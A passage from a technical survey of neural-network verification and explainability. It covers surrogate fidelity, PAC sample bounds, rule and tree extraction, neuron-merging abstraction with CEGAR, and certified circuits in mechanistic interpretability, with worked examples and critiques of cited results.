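The four-neuron network from the first section predicts class 1 exactly when x1 > x2 and 3x1 > 7x2. A simpler surrogate rule predicts class 1 exactly when x1 > x2. On the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the rule differs from the network only in the triangle where x1 is positive and x2 lies between 3x1/7 and x1, which covers 1/14 of the square, or about 7%.

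*Measured fidelity* is the share of sampled inputs on which the two models agree. If someone tests ten random points from the square, there is a 48% chance, (13/14)^10, that all ten miss the triangle where the models disagree, which gives a measured fidelity of 100%.

A *statistical guarantee* allows for the possibility that a surrogate fits the samples by luck. If a surrogate is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs, the chance that m independent samples reveal no error is less than e^(−εm). After 300 samples without an error, we can be 95% confident that the surrogate is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. This holds only if we chose the surrogate before sampling. If we pick it from 1,000 candidates because it fits the samples, there is a greater chance that some bad candidate fits by luck, so we need (ln 1,000 + ln 20)/0.01, or about 990, samples for the same guarantee.

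*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory, called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, to decision trees extracted from language models of the BERT family. The trees indicated that the models associate occupations with gender. Ozaki and colleagues allow a tree to misclassify up to k samples and assume that some tree in the chosen class matches the model exactly. For k = 0, their formula gives too small a sample, because one step of the proof treats 1 as smaller than ε. With two candidate trees, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, it gives 14 samples. A tree that is wrong on 10% of inputs would pass that test 23% of the time, more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows. Even with the correct sample size, the guarantee covers only inputs drawn the same way as the samples.

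*Certified fidelity* is agreement proved for every input in a region. Our rule is provably right on the entire half-plane x2 ≤ 0. If x1 > x2 and x2 ≤ 0, then 3x1 > 3x2 ≥ 7x2, so both conditions for class 1 hold. If x1 ≤ x2, the first condition fails. The proof doesn't extend to the upper half of the square, where the rule is sometimes wrong.

### Proved rules in the 1990s

Thrun proved extracted rules in the mid-1990s, before modern verifiers existed. *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* uses a method called *validity-interval analysis*, which gives every neuron an interval of possible values. To prove a rule, the program restricts the inputs to those that satisfy the rule's precondition and the output to values that contradict its conclusion. It then narrows the intervals by linear programming, working forwards and backwards through the network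 one layer at a time. If an interval becomes empty, no input can satisfy the precondition and contradict the conclusion, so the rule holds.

The backward steps can settle questions that simple bound propagation leaves open. In the first section, bound propagation returned "unknown" for the claim that the small network predicts class 1 whenever each coordinate is within 0.8 of (1, −1). Thrun's networks had smooth neurons, but the same reasoning works for ReLU and proves the claim without splitting any neuron:

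1. Going forwards, a lies between 0.4 and 3.6 and b between 0 and 1.6. The sum that feeds d is then always negative, so d is off.
2. Suppose the prediction is not class 1. With d off, c must be zero as well, so 0.5a ≤ 0.2b.
3. Since b is at most 1.6, a is at most 0.64. Since a is at least 0.4, b is at least 1.
4. If b is at least 1, then x1 + x2 ≥ 1. But x2 is at most −0.2, so x1 is at least 1.2 and a = x1 − x2 is at least 1.4. This contradicts the limit of 0.64.

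The method is sound but not complete. It treats each layer separately, so it can miss a contradiction that involves several layers at once.

Thrun tested it on a network that computes the position of a robot arm's tip from its joint angles. Some combinations of angles would drive the tip into the table. The program started from a random combination and widened the range of each angle in small steps, as long as it could prove that the answer stayed the same. According to one of the resulting rules, the arm is safe if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5° and the third's at most 27.3°. This rule covers 17.1% of all configurations by volume.

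Covering more of the space took many more rules. According to the paper's table, the first ten rules cover 30.2% of the space, the first hundred 47.8%, the first thousand 61.6% and the first ten thousand 84.4%. The claim in the text that 11 rules cover more than half doesn't fit the table. Rules close to the boundary between safe and unsafe each cover very little. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description", and doubted that every network has an accurate and compact set of rules.

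Like any mined property, these rules describe the network rather than the arm, so "safe" means only that the network computes a tip position clear of the table.

### Trees with measured fidelity

Thrun also suggested learning a decision tree from the network's training data and trying to prove each of the tree's rules. Most later work left out the proofs. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) find that most common surrogates only have to agree with the original model on a finite set of inputs.

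*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes an algorithm for extracting a decision tree from a trained model. In ordinary tree learning, few training examples reach the deeper branches. The algorithm therefore fits a probability distribution to the training data and, for each branch, samples new inputs that satisfy all the tests above it. It labels these inputs with the original model and chooses the test that best separates the labels.

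The table shows the trees' fidelity to three neural networks that classify medical data. Fidelity is measured on held-out data by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect agreement. CART is a standard tree-learning algorithm.

| Dataset | Size of dataset | New algorithm | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 366 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
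| Prostate cancer | 97 | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The new trees match the networks better in all three comparisons, but the datasets are small, so the measurements are rough. With 97 cases in total, adding a few patients to the test set or removing a few could change the ranking.

The paper also proves that, with enough samples, the extracted tree comes arbitrarily close to the tree that the same step-by-step procedure would build from unlimited data. This does not guarantee fidelity to the network, because the tree built from unlimited data may itself differ from the network. On the small network, any tree with a single test on x1 or x2 disagrees with the network on at least 5/28 (about 18%) of the square, however many samples are used.

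### What a proof about the tree covers

Decision trees are much easier to verify than networks, so *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, a method for extracting trees from networks that control a system or play a game. VIPER runs the current tree, records what the network would have done in every situation the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on all the records so far. It gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action could do more harm.

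The team tried it on a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and the player catches it with a paddle at the bottom. The network had 600 neurons, according to a poster by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, and the extracted tree had 31 nodes. Both played perfectly in tests. The team then used Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, to check whether the tree could ever lose. Because the ball moves in straight lines and the tree uses simple comparisons, 40 steps of the game can be written as a formula of linear inequalities.

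Within five seconds, Z3 found that the tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The team found two fixes: adding one test at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer. With either fix, Z3 proved that the tree never loses as long as the ball's vertical speed stays above a set minimum.

Neither the counterexample nor the proof applies to the network. Bastani and colleagues note that the network does not fail in the situation where Z3 found that the tree fails, but that they cannot know whether it fails in others. The network may therefore have faults that the tree lacks, even though both had perfect scores.

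This is no problem for VIPER's intended use, because the tree replaces the network in operation. But if the network stays in use, a proof about the tree proves nothing about the running system. The paper's speed comparison has a similar limitation, because it uses a separately trained network rather than the one from which the tree was extracted. Robustness checks took under 3 seconds per input for the tree, which plays Atari Pong. For the network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds, and one check timed out after an hour.

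### Checking both models in one query

To carry a proof over from the surrogate to the network, we must prove that the two agree on the region in question. A verifier can do this by searching the region for an input on which their answers differ or, if both models output numbers, differ by more than a chosen tolerance. If no such input exists, the surrogate's fidelity is certified for that region.

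For a decision tree, the query splits into smaller ones. The tests on the path to a leaf limit each input feature to a range, and the leaf assigns one class to everything within those ranges. Certifying the tree therefore means proving one rule per leaf, of the form "if the input lies in this box, then the network predicts this class". Where a leaf's rule is proved, the tree can stand in for the network. For each of the other leaves, the verifier returns a counterexample unless it runs out of time, and these counterexamples can be used as new training data for the tree.

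Our rule for the small network can fail in two ways:

- **x1 ≤ x2, but the network predicts class 1.** This never happens. Neuron a is off, so c is zero, and the score for class 1 cannot be positive.
- **x1 > x2, but the network does not predict class 1.** This happens at (1, 0.8), for example, where the network predicts class 2. It cannot happen where x2 ≤ 0.

The rule as a whole is false on the full square, but one half of it is certified there. Every input that the network puts in class 1 satisfies x1 > x2.

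Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, uses a joint query to compare a network with itself. For example, the claim that raising an applicant's income never lowers the network's score involves two inputs, so an ordinary precondition on a single input can't express it. Two copies of the network side by side form one larger network, and a verifier can then handle the claim like any other.

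Joint queries can also return more than a yes or no. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) compares a neural network with a surrogate made of eight decision trees, in a small region around each of 100 test inputs. It distinguishes regions where the two models never disagree, regions where they disagree with a probability below 10%, and the rest. This is useful when the models disagree in only a small part of a region.

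When a network is approximated in several steps, each step needs its own check. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), a small ReLU network imitates one part of a language model, and a short program imitates the small network. For a task about quotation marks, the program matched the examples used to select it, but the solver found an input for which the language model's component and the small network both output a single quote while the program outputs a double one. When such a check succeeds, the proof covers only the small network or a finite table of the component's outputs, not the whole language model.

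### Regions of trust from queries alone

A joint query requires the network's weights, but the method in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) only requires running the model and seeing its output. It starts from a local explanation, such as a linear formula that approximates the model around one input, and searches for the largest cube around that input in which the formula's output stays within 0.25 of the model's. It samples points in a cube, then tries a larger cube if every point passes and a smaller one if any fails.

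They compare three ways to sample: evenly across the cube, in clusters around random centres, and in clusters that gradually concentrate where agreement was worst. The reasoning behind the statistical guarantee above also applies to even sampling. If a share F of the cube violates the limit, Q samples all miss the violating region with probability at most e^(−QF). But F is unknown. If it is one part in 10,000, then 1,000 samples all miss the region about 90% of the time. The team estimates the distribution of agreement from the samples, but in a cube that passed, those samples contain no violation.

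The three strategies were tested on a function with a known answer. In ten dimensions, the correct cube extends 0.1 from the centre in every direction. With ten queries per cube, the concentrating strategy returned an average of 0.142. With 10,000 queries, it found the correct 0.1, but the ordinary cluster strategy returned 0.117, so at least some of the cubes "certified" by the cluster strategy contained violations. In 1,000 dimensions with 10,000 queries, all three strategies came within about 10% of the correct value in 0.6 to 14 seconds. An existing optimisation tool adapted to the task took nearly five minutes.

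The method's advantage is that it works on any model, including ResNet50, a photograph classifier too large for the exact methods in the previous sections. Dhurandhar and colleagues also reuse an explanation for other inputs inside its cube, which cut the number of queries by more than 80% on home-equity loan data. A wrong cube does limited harm in that setting, but the word "certified" would be misleading in a safety argument because the sampling is likely to miss rare violations.

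### Exact conversion

A surrogate that computes the same function as the network has perfect fidelity. Any ReLU network can be converted into such a surrogate, a decision tree with a linear formula at each leaf. The tree tests whether each neuron is active, layer by layer. Each test is a linear inequality in the inputs because the earlier tests fix which neurons are active in the previous layers. For the small network, the tree tests x1 > x2, then x1 + x2 > 0, then the boundaries of c and d where needed, and it has six leaves. The two tests x1 > x2 and 3x1 > 7x2 are enough to decide whether the class is 1.

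These tests combine both inputs, but VIPER and the 2017 algorithm usually build trees that compare one input at a time with a threshold. The boundaries of such trees are staircases, and a staircase with finitely many steps cannot match a slanted line exactly.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) reports that converting networks into exactly equivalent decision trees made verification much faster on two standard control problems. Because the trees are equivalent, anything proved about them also holds for the networks, which is not true of VIPER's tree. But a tree may need a leaf for every linear region of the network, and even an aircraft network with 300 neurons had tens of thousands of regions.

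Perfect fidelity is easy to reach if the tree can be any size. *LIMEtree* (2020) explains image classifications with trees over a finite set of yes-or-no features, so every combination can be checked. With unlimited depth, the trees matched the network perfectly, but a tree may need a separate leaf for each combination to do this, which makes it no more readable than a table of the network's answers.

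Converting a network to a Boolean circuit has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Wurm considers networks whose inputs are 0 or 1, whose weights and biases are −1, 0 or 1, and whose neurons output only 0 or 1. If a neuron outputs 1 when its sum is positive, then x1 + x2 − 1 computes "x1 and x2", x1 + x2 computes "x1 or x2", and 1 − x1 computes "not x1", so any circuit can be converted to such a network. The network can also be converted to a compact circuit, because each neuron only compares two counts, which a small circuit can do. But the resulting circuit is as hard to analyse as the network. Checking whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem with no known fast solution.

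The difficulty of testing equivalence depends on which models are compared. A program can compare two decision trees in polynomial time by going through their leaves. Vidal and Ferry report that it is NP-hard to decide whether a single tree computes the same function as a voting collection of trees. Wurm proves that checking a rule extracted from a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A wrong rule therefore always has a counterexample that is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast general way to confirm that a rule is right.

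The proof also implies that the simplest possible surrogate is hard to certify. Wurm turns a 3SAT puzzle into a network that outputs zero for all inputs between 0 and 1 if the puzzle has no solution, and reaches 1 somewhere if it has one. A fast method to certify the one-leaf tree "always zero" would therefore solve every such puzzle. (Wurm writes that no one had previously tried to verify extracted rules, although Thrun had done so three decades earlier.)

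Vidal and Ferry describe a compromise that demands exact agreement only in regions that contain data or plausible inputs. This takes less computation than demanding agreement everywhere, and it gives a stronger guarantee than agreement on a sample. However, it requires a definition of "plausible", which nobody has for photographs.

### Where the disagreements lie

A fidelity figure is an average that depends on where the test inputs fall. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured this effect on a small network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. Burger chose 50 points on the decision boundary, where the network gives each class a probability of about 50%. For each point, Burger trained a logistic model to imitate the network on 3,000 random inputs around that point. The error is the average squared difference between the two models' probabilities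 on new inputs.

| Distance from the explained point | Share of test inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| all distances | 100% | 0.0536 |

The surrogate's error near the point it was meant to explain was about twice its overall error. The overall error hides this because only 4.3% of the test inputs fell near that point. The problem gets much worse with more input dimensions. If we scatter points in the same way in ten dimensions, fewer than two in a billion land within 0.3 of the centre, so the overall error would contain practically no information about the error there.

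Test inputs may also be impossible. Burger found that randomly varying all five numerical features in census data produced physically impossible inputs in 73% of cases, mostly because capital gains or losses were negative. Fidelity on such inputs doesn't show how the model treats real people. Surrogates with nearly equal fidelity can also give different explanations. In another test on census data, changing how the program combined feature values barely changed the error (from 0.0064 to 0.0066), but it changed which feature was rated most important in 20% of cases.

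Even perfect fidelity only means that the surrogate matches the network. Eshbaugh (2025), in *"Faithful to What?"*, argues that readers often also take it to mean that the surrogate captures what makes the network's predictions good. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear formula to the network's outputs. The formula explained 92% of the variation in those outputs. The network explained 87% of the variation in the actual costs, but the formula explained only 67%. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs explained 78%, so it predicted them better than the surrogate did.

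For least-squares fits judged on the same data, the surrogate can fall behind the direct formula by at most the share of variation that the network leaves unexplained, here 13 percentage points. The gap between those last two figures, 11 points, is close to that maximum. A linear surrogate of a very accurate network would do nearly as well as the best linear formula, although it would still miss whatever the network gains by being non-linear.

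A surrogate can also be more accurate than the network it imitates. Eshbaugh trained another network on California house prices, leaving out the districts with the highest and lowest incomes. In the high-income districts, a linear surrogate predicted prices more accurately than the network did, although its fidelity to the network was about the same as in the income range used for training. A surrogate that matched the network exactly would have been less accurate there.

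## Replacing a network with a smaller one that is easier to verify

A proof about a surrogate can carry over to the original network even if the two don't match exactly, as long as the surrogate errs in a known direction. For example, if a small network's output is never below the original's on the same input, then proving that the small network never exceeds 10 proves the same of the original. A smaller or looser model built with such a guarantee is called an *abstraction*. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) builds one by merging neurons, which leaves the solver with fewer on/off cases to consider.

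### Sorting the neurons

The program first labels each neuron by its effect on the output. Raising the value of an *inc* neuron raises the output, and raising the value of a *dec* neuron lowers it. The program assigns these labels by working backwards from the output. A neuron with a positive weight to an inc neuron is also inc, and a negative weight reverses the label.

Many neurons get conflicting labels. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron with outgoing weights of 2 and −1 to two inc neurons and 4 to a dec neuron. The weight of 2 makes it inc, but the other two make it dec. To resolve the conflict without changing the network's output, the program replaces the neuron with two copies that have the same incoming weights. One copy keeps the outgoing weight of 2 and is inc, and the other keeps −1 and 4 and is dec.

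The 2019 method also separates positive from negative outgoing weights, so it would make three copies of the neuron here and up to four in general. An ACAS Xu network can grow from 300 to 1,200 hidden neurons before the first merge. Liu and colleagues showed that two copies of each neuron are always enough.

### Merging two neurons

Neurons in the same layer can merge if they have the same labels. A merged inc neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights on each connection, and a merged dec neuron takes the smaller. The outgoing weights are added together.

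*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with one input x and two inc neurons, ReLU(10x) and ReLU(x), whose outgoing weights are 3 and 4. Merging them produces the neuron ReLU(10x) with an outgoing weight of 7.

| Input | Original output | Merged output |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 × 200 + 4 × 20 = 680 | 7 × 200 = 1,400 |
| 21 | 3 × 210 + 4 × 21 = 714 | 7 × 210 = 1,470 |

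The merged neuron's value is at least as high as the value of either neuron it replaces. Since both neurons push the output up, merging them cannot lower it.

This argument requires nonnegative incoming values. If two neurons have incoming weights of −1 and −2 and the input is −1, they output 1 and 2, but the merged neuron takes the larger weight, −1, and outputs only 1. A network's inputs, unlike ReLU outputs, can be negative, so they have to be shifted before neurons in the first hidden layer can be merged safely.

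### Prove, test and split

The merged network's output may be too high to prove a property that is true. In the example, the original never exceeds 800 for inputs from 20 to 21, but the merged network reaches 1,470. The program deals with this by *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR), a loop that was already well established in other kinds of verification:

1. Merge neurons to get a small network.
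2. Ask the verifier whether the small network has the property. If it does, so does the original, and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, run the original network on the verifier's counterexample. If the original also violates the property, the property is false, and the loop ends.
4. If the original does not violate it, the counterexample is *spurious*. Split some of the merged neurons and return to step 2.

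The loop must end, provided the verifier always finishes, because enough splitting restores the original network.

Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, trace the loop on a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, checking the claim that its output never exceeds 14. After two merges, the network outputs 16 at (0, 1), but the original outputs 9, so the counterexample is spurious. Undoing one merge produces a network whose output always lies between those of the other two. At (3, 1), for example, the original outputs −6, the partly split network 1 and the fully merged network 6.

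The 2019 program scores each original neuron by multiplying its error on the spurious counterexample by the largest change that merging made to its incoming weights, then splits off the neuron with the highest score. Suppose three inc neurons with incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3) are merged into one with weights (4, −1). If the counterexample gives them the inputs (1, 0), the original neurons have values 1, 4 and 2, while the merged one has 4. The scores are 3 × 3 = 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 2 × 2 = 4 for the third, so the program splits off the first.

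### Results on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues used Marabou as the verifier, with a limit of 20 hours per query. They checked two safety properties on each of the 45 networks, then ran 20 robustness queries per network. The median times cover only queries that both versions solved.

| | Safety properties | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 90 | 900 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
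| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Average final size (originally 310 neurons) | 385 | 104 |

On the safety properties, merging solved more queries and was about 60 times faster, although the final networks were on average larger than the originals. The team suggests these networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

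On the robustness queries, merging was usually almost instant but solved 88 fewer than Marabou alone. These queries were also fairly easy, because they used inputs chosen so that the best advisory was far ahead of the second-best, and checked only whether those two could change places. It is hard to know in advance which method will do better on a given query, so running both in parallel seems sensible.

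Liu and colleagues later tested the 2019 tool on robustness queries with a one-hour limit. The tool's final networks averaged between 684 and 887 hidden neurons, more than twice as many as the originals. At the largest perturbation tested, the tool solved at most 327 of 900 queries.

### Freezing neurons

Liu and colleagues' own tool can also *freeze* a neuron. It replaces an inc neuron with the highest value that neuron can take in the input region, or a dec neuron with its lowest value. The tool then folds this constant into the next layer's biases and removes the neuron.

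Suppose we want to prove that the four-neuron network from the first section predicts class 1 whenever each input coordinate is within 0.5 of (1, −1). We must then show that the output d − c stays negative. Neurons b and d are inc, while a and c are dec. No two neurons in the same layer have the same label, so we can't merge any. But b is at most 1 on this square, so we can freeze it at 1. Then c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2) and d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1). Since a is at least 1, c is at least 0.3 and d is zero, which proves the claim with one neuron fewer.

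If each coordinate can move by 0.8, b can reach 1.6. Freezing b at 1.6 makes c and d both zero at (0.2, −0.2), so the classes appear to tie. In the original network, b is zero at that point and class 1 scores 0.2 higher. This counterexample is spurious, so the program has to restore b.

The tool chooses between merging and freezing by estimating which loses less accuracy. On ACAS Xu, it solved at least 881 of 900 queries at each of the four perturbation sizes, and its final networks averaged 210 to 271 hidden neurons. On a CIFAR-10 network with 600 hidden neurons, Marabou solved 34 of 48 queries with the tool and 16 without it. On the easiest MNIST queries, the extra work made it slower, taking 100 seconds instead of 60.

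Liu and colleagues also found that the order in which neurons are merged can change the merged weights, whereas the 2019 paper treats these weights as depending only on which neurons are grouped together. Suppose p feeds r and q feeds s, each with a weight of 1, and the weights from p to s and from q to r are zero. Merging r with s and then p with q gives a connection with weight 2, but the reverse order gives 1. If the program undoes merges in the wrong order, the resulting network may no longer be an upper bound on the original. Their tool therefore records which merges depend on which others.

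### Reusing proofs and raising the threshold

After each split, the verifier normally starts from scratch, but the 2022 residual-reasoning method reuses some of what the verifier has already proved. Suppose the verifier has shown that the merged network has no counterexample with a certain merged inc neuron on, and the program then splits that neuron into two. If both new neurons are on for some input, the merged neuron would have been on too, and the merged network's output would have been at least as high. The verifier can therefore skip the case where both are on, provided it has made matching choices for the other neurons.

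Elboher and colleagues achieved a modest gain, reducing the number of timeouts from 125 to 102 on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit. The bookkeeping took nearly 10% of the running time, and the method requires changes to the verifier.

Cohen and colleagues tried to avoid spurious counterexamples by changing the property as well. In their example, the merged network outputs at least 1,400 and the original at most 714, so merging adds at least 686. The program can therefore raise the threshold for the merged network from 800 to 1,486. The merged network's highest output is 1,470, so it passes.

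However, the bound of 714 already proves that the original network never exceeds 800. In every proof that uses a raised threshold, the original's upper bound is likewise enough, without any merging. The threshold rises by the merged network's lower bound minus the original's upper bound. If the merged network passes, its lower bound is within the raised threshold, so the original's upper bound must be within the old one.

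The new tool finished 2,674 queries on ACAS Xu and MNIST, against 1,618 for the 2019 method. This reported improvement is hard to interpret because the 2019 method timed out on 501 of the ACAS Xu robustness queries in this evaluation, but on only 116 in the residual-reasoning study, which used the same number of queries and the same time limit.

### Merging neurons that behave alike

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi et al., 2020) uses data to choose which neurons to merge. It runs the network on a set of inputs, records each neuron's values and groups neurons with similar values by k-means clustering. One neuron from each group then replaces the others, keeping its own incoming weights and taking over the outgoing weights of the whole group.

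The resulting network resembles the original more closely than one built to give upper bounds, but its output can be higher or lower than the original's, so a proof about it applies to the original only with an error term. Ashok and colleagues measure how far each neuron's values are from those of its representative, then widen the verifier's bounds by that amount at every layer. If the predicted class still has the highest score under the wider bounds, they count the original network as verified.

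They tested this on an MNIST network with six layers of 300 neurons, using DeepPoly, a bound-propagation verifier. DeepPoly alone proved robustness for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes.

| Neurons removed | Images verified for the original | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 14.7% | 195 | 36 min |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 min |
| 19.4% | 0 | 34 min |

In the last row, DeepPoly still proved robustness for 196 images on the smaller network, but the error terms were too large to transfer any of these proofs to the original network. A network of the same shape could lose 40% of its neurons with a 0.2 percentage point drop in accuracy. Many more neurons can therefore be merged if the smaller network only has to behave similarly on data than if its proofs must also hold for the original.

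Even the transferred proofs have a gap, because the method measures the distances only on the chosen data points, while a sound error term has to hold for every input in the perturbation region. For example, a network with two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and outgoing weights 1 and −1 outputs x. Both neurons are zero at x = 0, so if that is the only data point, the measured distance between them is zero, but the merged network outputs zero for every x.

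*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) describes a method that meets this requirement. It computes a guaranteed range for each neuron over the whole region and merges neurons with similar ranges. It then represents their possible contribution as an interval and adds it to the next layer's bias. Bassan and colleagues used this kind of merging to compute their provable explanations faster.

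In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a two-part proof that would let an independent program check such results. One part shows that the smaller network has the property, and the other shows that its output range always contains the original network's output. They had not yet implemented or evaluated this method. An error in their example shows why the second part is needed. Three merged neurons have ranges of 0, 0 and 0.09 to 0.11, and outgoing weights of 1, 1 and −5, so they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 in total. But the inequalities printed for the solver use an interval from −0.05 to 0.45, which doesn't overlap with the correct one, so a proof based on them would not apply to the original network.

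### Counterexamples without merging

The strongest current verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, keep every neuron and use branch and bound. Apart from DeepAbstract's, the speed-ups from merging reported above were measured against Marabou or Planet, which are both solver-based, so they don't show that merging would help verifiers like α,β-CROWN.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) applies the counterexample-guided idea to α,β-CROWN. When a proof fails, the modified verifier finds the input where the bound is worst. If the original network satisfies the property at that input, it splits the neuron whose loose bound contributed most to the failure.

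For example, suppose one neuron's incoming sum can range from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4, and their sums at the spurious counterexample are 8 and 0. The straight-line upper bounds then exceed the true ReLU values by 1 and 2, respectively. With equal weights, splitting the second neuron removes twice as much error, even though the first has a wider range.

The results are mixed. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average number of cases fell from 1,699 with a standard splitting rule to 8, and the time fell from 9.8 to 7.1 seconds. On another, the average number of cases rose from 33,533 to 52,884. An older rule that tries several splits before choosing one had a lower average time on three of the four networks.

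### One property at a time

We can use a network merged by the 2019 rules to prove that an output never exceeds a limit, but not that it never falls below one. To prove a lower limit, we have to reverse the sign of the output, which turns every inc neuron into a dec neuron and vice versa, and then merge again.

Properties that involve several outputs need extra neurons. To prove that y2 never exceeds y1 or y3, Elboher and colleagues add t1 = ReLU(y2 − y1) and t2 = ReLU(y2 − y3), and use t1 + t2 as the new output, which is positive exactly when y2 exceeds at least one of the other two. A different property generally needs a different output, new labels and a new merged network. The interval method gives both upper and lower bounds, but they hold only in the input region used to compute the ranges.

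A smaller network is also not necessarily easy to read. A decision-tree surrogate is meant to give the same answers as the network, whereas the merged network above outputs 1,400 when the original outputs 680. Merging groups neurons by whether they increase or decrease the output, even if they respond to different features. For example, merging inc neurons with incoming weights (1, −1) and (4, −3) gives a neuron with weights (4, −1), a combination that neither original had. The networks used to settle the ACAS Xu queries still averaged about 100 to 900 neurons, depending on the tool and the queries.

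A person may learn more from the record of what the program merged or froze than from the merged network. In the four-neuron example, the proof succeeded with b frozen at 1, so the exact value of b doesn't matter for the prediction near (1, −1).

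## Circuits and small transformers with proved behaviour

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out which components of a network produce a behaviour and what steps those components carry out. They usually test an explanation by running the network on examples, which doesn't show whether the explanation holds for other inputs. Some groups have turned such explanations into statements that a program can prove.

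### Circuits and patching

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components, such as neurons, image filters or attention heads, that supposedly produces a given behaviour by itself. Researchers test a circuit by *patching* every component outside it, which means replacing the component's value with one that doesn't come from the current input, such as zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on another input. If the output stays close to the original network's, the circuit counts as faithful.

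Testing a circuit on examples can mislead, even for the four-neuron network from the first section. At (1, −1), a is 2, c is 1, and b and d are zero, so the circuit {a, c}, with b and d patched to zero, gives exactly the same scores as the network. But at (1.5, −0.5), b is 1, and the score for class 1 is 0.8 in the network and 1 in the circuit.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define two guarantees that rule out such surprises within a tolerance δ:

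- An *input-robust* circuit stays within δ of the network's scores for every input in a region, with the removed components patched to fixed values.
- A *patching-robust* circuit stays within δ of the network's scores at chosen reference inputs, whichever input in the region supplies the values of the removed components.

Suppose each coordinate may differ from (1, −1) by up to 0.5. Then b lies between 0 and 1, c is always on and d is always off. Patching b to zero changes the scores by 0.2b, so {a, c} is input-robust if δ is at least 0.2. To check patching-robustness at (1, −1), we hold the input there and let b take any value from 0 to 1. The score for class 1 can then fall from 1 to as low as 0.8, so δ must again be at least 0.2. In other networks the two guarantees can differ.

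To check input-robustness, a verifier gives the network and a copy of the circuit the same input, using the kind of joint query described earlier for comparing a network with a surrogate. To check patching-robustness, it gives them separate inputs. The circuit runs on the reference input, while the network runs on any input in the region and passes the circuit the values of its removed components.

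### Four grades of minimality

A smaller circuit is easier to study, so the program tries to delete components one at a time, as earlier methods did with pixels and neurons. This is less reliable for circuits because their components can cancel each other out.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so any value XORed with itself gives 0. Their network has six components:

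- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six, which equals x2 because the duplicates cancel. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its components always equals x2.

| Grade | Example | What can still go |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 | At least one component, such as v1, must stay; others may be removable |
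| Locally minimal | v1, v2, v3 | No single component, but v2 and v3 can go together |
| Subset-minimal | v2, v4 | Nothing, alone or in a group |
| Cardinally minimal | v1 | Nothing, and no faithful circuit is smaller |

The last two grades correspond to the minimal and minimum sets from earlier sections. In general, repeated deletion passes guarantee only a locally minimal circuit, and the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of components.

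As with pixels and neurons, one pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if the test is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The XOR test is not monotonic, since {v1} passes but {v1, v2} fails.

Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both kinds of robustness makes the test monotonic under two conditions. The patching region must include the input region, and any mixture of neuron values from different inputs must be one the network can produce. The second condition is demanding, and the small network does not meet it. There, a reaches 3 at (1.5, −1.5) and b reaches 1 at (1.5, −0.5), but no input in the square gives both values.

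### What certification costs

The team used networks from the verification literature, including a small TaxiNet. They built circuits from neurons for MNIST and from filters for the other networks. For each of 100 batches of inputs, they ran the deletion algorithm once with tests on sampled inputs and once with α,β-CROWN proofs. The averages for input-robustness are below.

| Dataset | Sampled: size, time | Sampled circuits faithful across the region | Certified: size, time |
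|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 filters, 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2 filters, 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 neurons, 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons, 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 filters, 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6 filters, 991 s |
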